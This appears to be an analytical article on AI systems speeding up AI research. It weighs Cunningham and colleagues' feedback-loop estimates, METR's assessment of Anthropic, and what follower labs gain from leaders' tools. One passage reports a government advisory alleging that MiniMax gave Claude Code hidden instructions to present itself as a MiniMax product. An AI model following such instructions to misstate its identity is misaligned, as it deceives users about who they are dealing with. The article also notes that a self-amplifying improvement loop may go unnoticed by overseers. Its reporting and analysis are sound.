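If a is 0.6 and both b and c are 0.5, the total is 0.85. Better AI still helps, but each gain leads to a smaller one, so growth slows unless the developer adds staff or chips. Studies of other industries usually put a well below 1, so AI has to make up the difference for the total to reach 1.

To apply this to real models, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on Epoch AI's index. They find that each point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%, enough to double it every five points. From engineers' reported gains, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared, which doubles it every eight points.

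They conclude that the loop is "not currently strong enough" to sustain itself, although it seems to be getting stronger. This is compatible with METR's result, since Anthropic kept adding computing power throughout the year METR measured. But the 9% rests partly on the kind of self-report that METR distrusts, and the paper came out seven weeks before METR's assessment. The paper and the assessment are also not fully independent, because Cunningham and one of his co-authors, Whitfill, work at METR.

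*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows that a loop of AI improving AI can start to amplify itself before anyone sees progress accelerate, and that progress can be fast without such a loop. Measuring the pace of progress is therefore not enough to tell whether one has begun. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how quickly their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

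They also warn that AI might get much better at AI research without improving as much at other valuable work. A leader could then pull far ahead in training methods while its customers noticed a smaller difference.

METR looked for limits that might stop Anthropic from accelerating further in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments, and found no strong evidence of any. It has little confidence in this conclusion because it changed its mind several times as more data arrived. More automation may also ease some limits. For example, Claude now checks every proposed change to Anthropic's code, and a retrospective test suggested that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused past failures of the claude.ai service.

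### What followers gain from AI

All these measurements come from one leader. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards a model that can advance AI research by March 2028, but that goal doesn't show how much AI speeds up its work today.

There is much less evidence about followers. The advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI says that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write, analyse and refine its own software. MiniMax also allegedly gave Claude Code hidden instructions to identify itself as a MiniMax product. The agencies don't say how many engineers used the tool or how much time it saved them. If the claim is true, at least one Chinese developer has used a leader's AI for its daily work as well as for training data.

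Access to such tools could matter a lot. If each point raises research productivity by 9%, a follower using only its own model, eight points behind the leader's, would get half as much research as the leader from the same staff and chips. If it could use the leader's public model, it would trail only by the gap between that model and the leader's internal one, estimated earlier at 2.5 to 5 points, and the leader would be 1.2 to 1.5 times as productive. Measures that keep Chinese developers off Claude to prevent distillation therefore also deprive them of a research tool, which might eventually set them back more than the loss of distillation.

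A short delay in getting better models may also matter more than it used to. By Anthropic's index, a follower whose models in August 2026 were as good as Anthropic's had been in February could have let AI lead less than 1% of its research, while Anthropic had reached 26%. This comparison assumes that automation depends only on the model. But a follower could learn from others how to organise work around AI agents, and so automate its research faster than Anthropic did.

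A follower with access to the same model as a leader would not have the same amount of AI labour. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. According to Epoch AI, this kind of advantage could widen the capability gap even if the ratio of leaders' to followers' computing power stayed the same.

So far, the gap between public models doesn't show that leaders have accelerated much more than followers. If Anthropic was at the frontier in October 2025 and then doubled its pace from 15 to 30 points a year, followers still improving by 15 points a year would have fallen about 10 points further behind by June 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5. But the whole gap between open and closed models was only about 8 points in the spring and 5 at the start of September. Either followers sped up too, or Anthropic's index exaggerates its progress,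 or Anthropic was catching up with other leaders for part of that time. Followers could have sped up by copying or distilling more, without automating their own research.

Anthropic seems to think that others could copy at least part of its speed-up. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts to METR's report partly on commercial grounds and partly because the details risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". A description of the speed-up would be of little use to rivals if it came only from having the best model and the most chips. Any part that comes from know-how could spread through departing staff and published papers, as earlier methods did.
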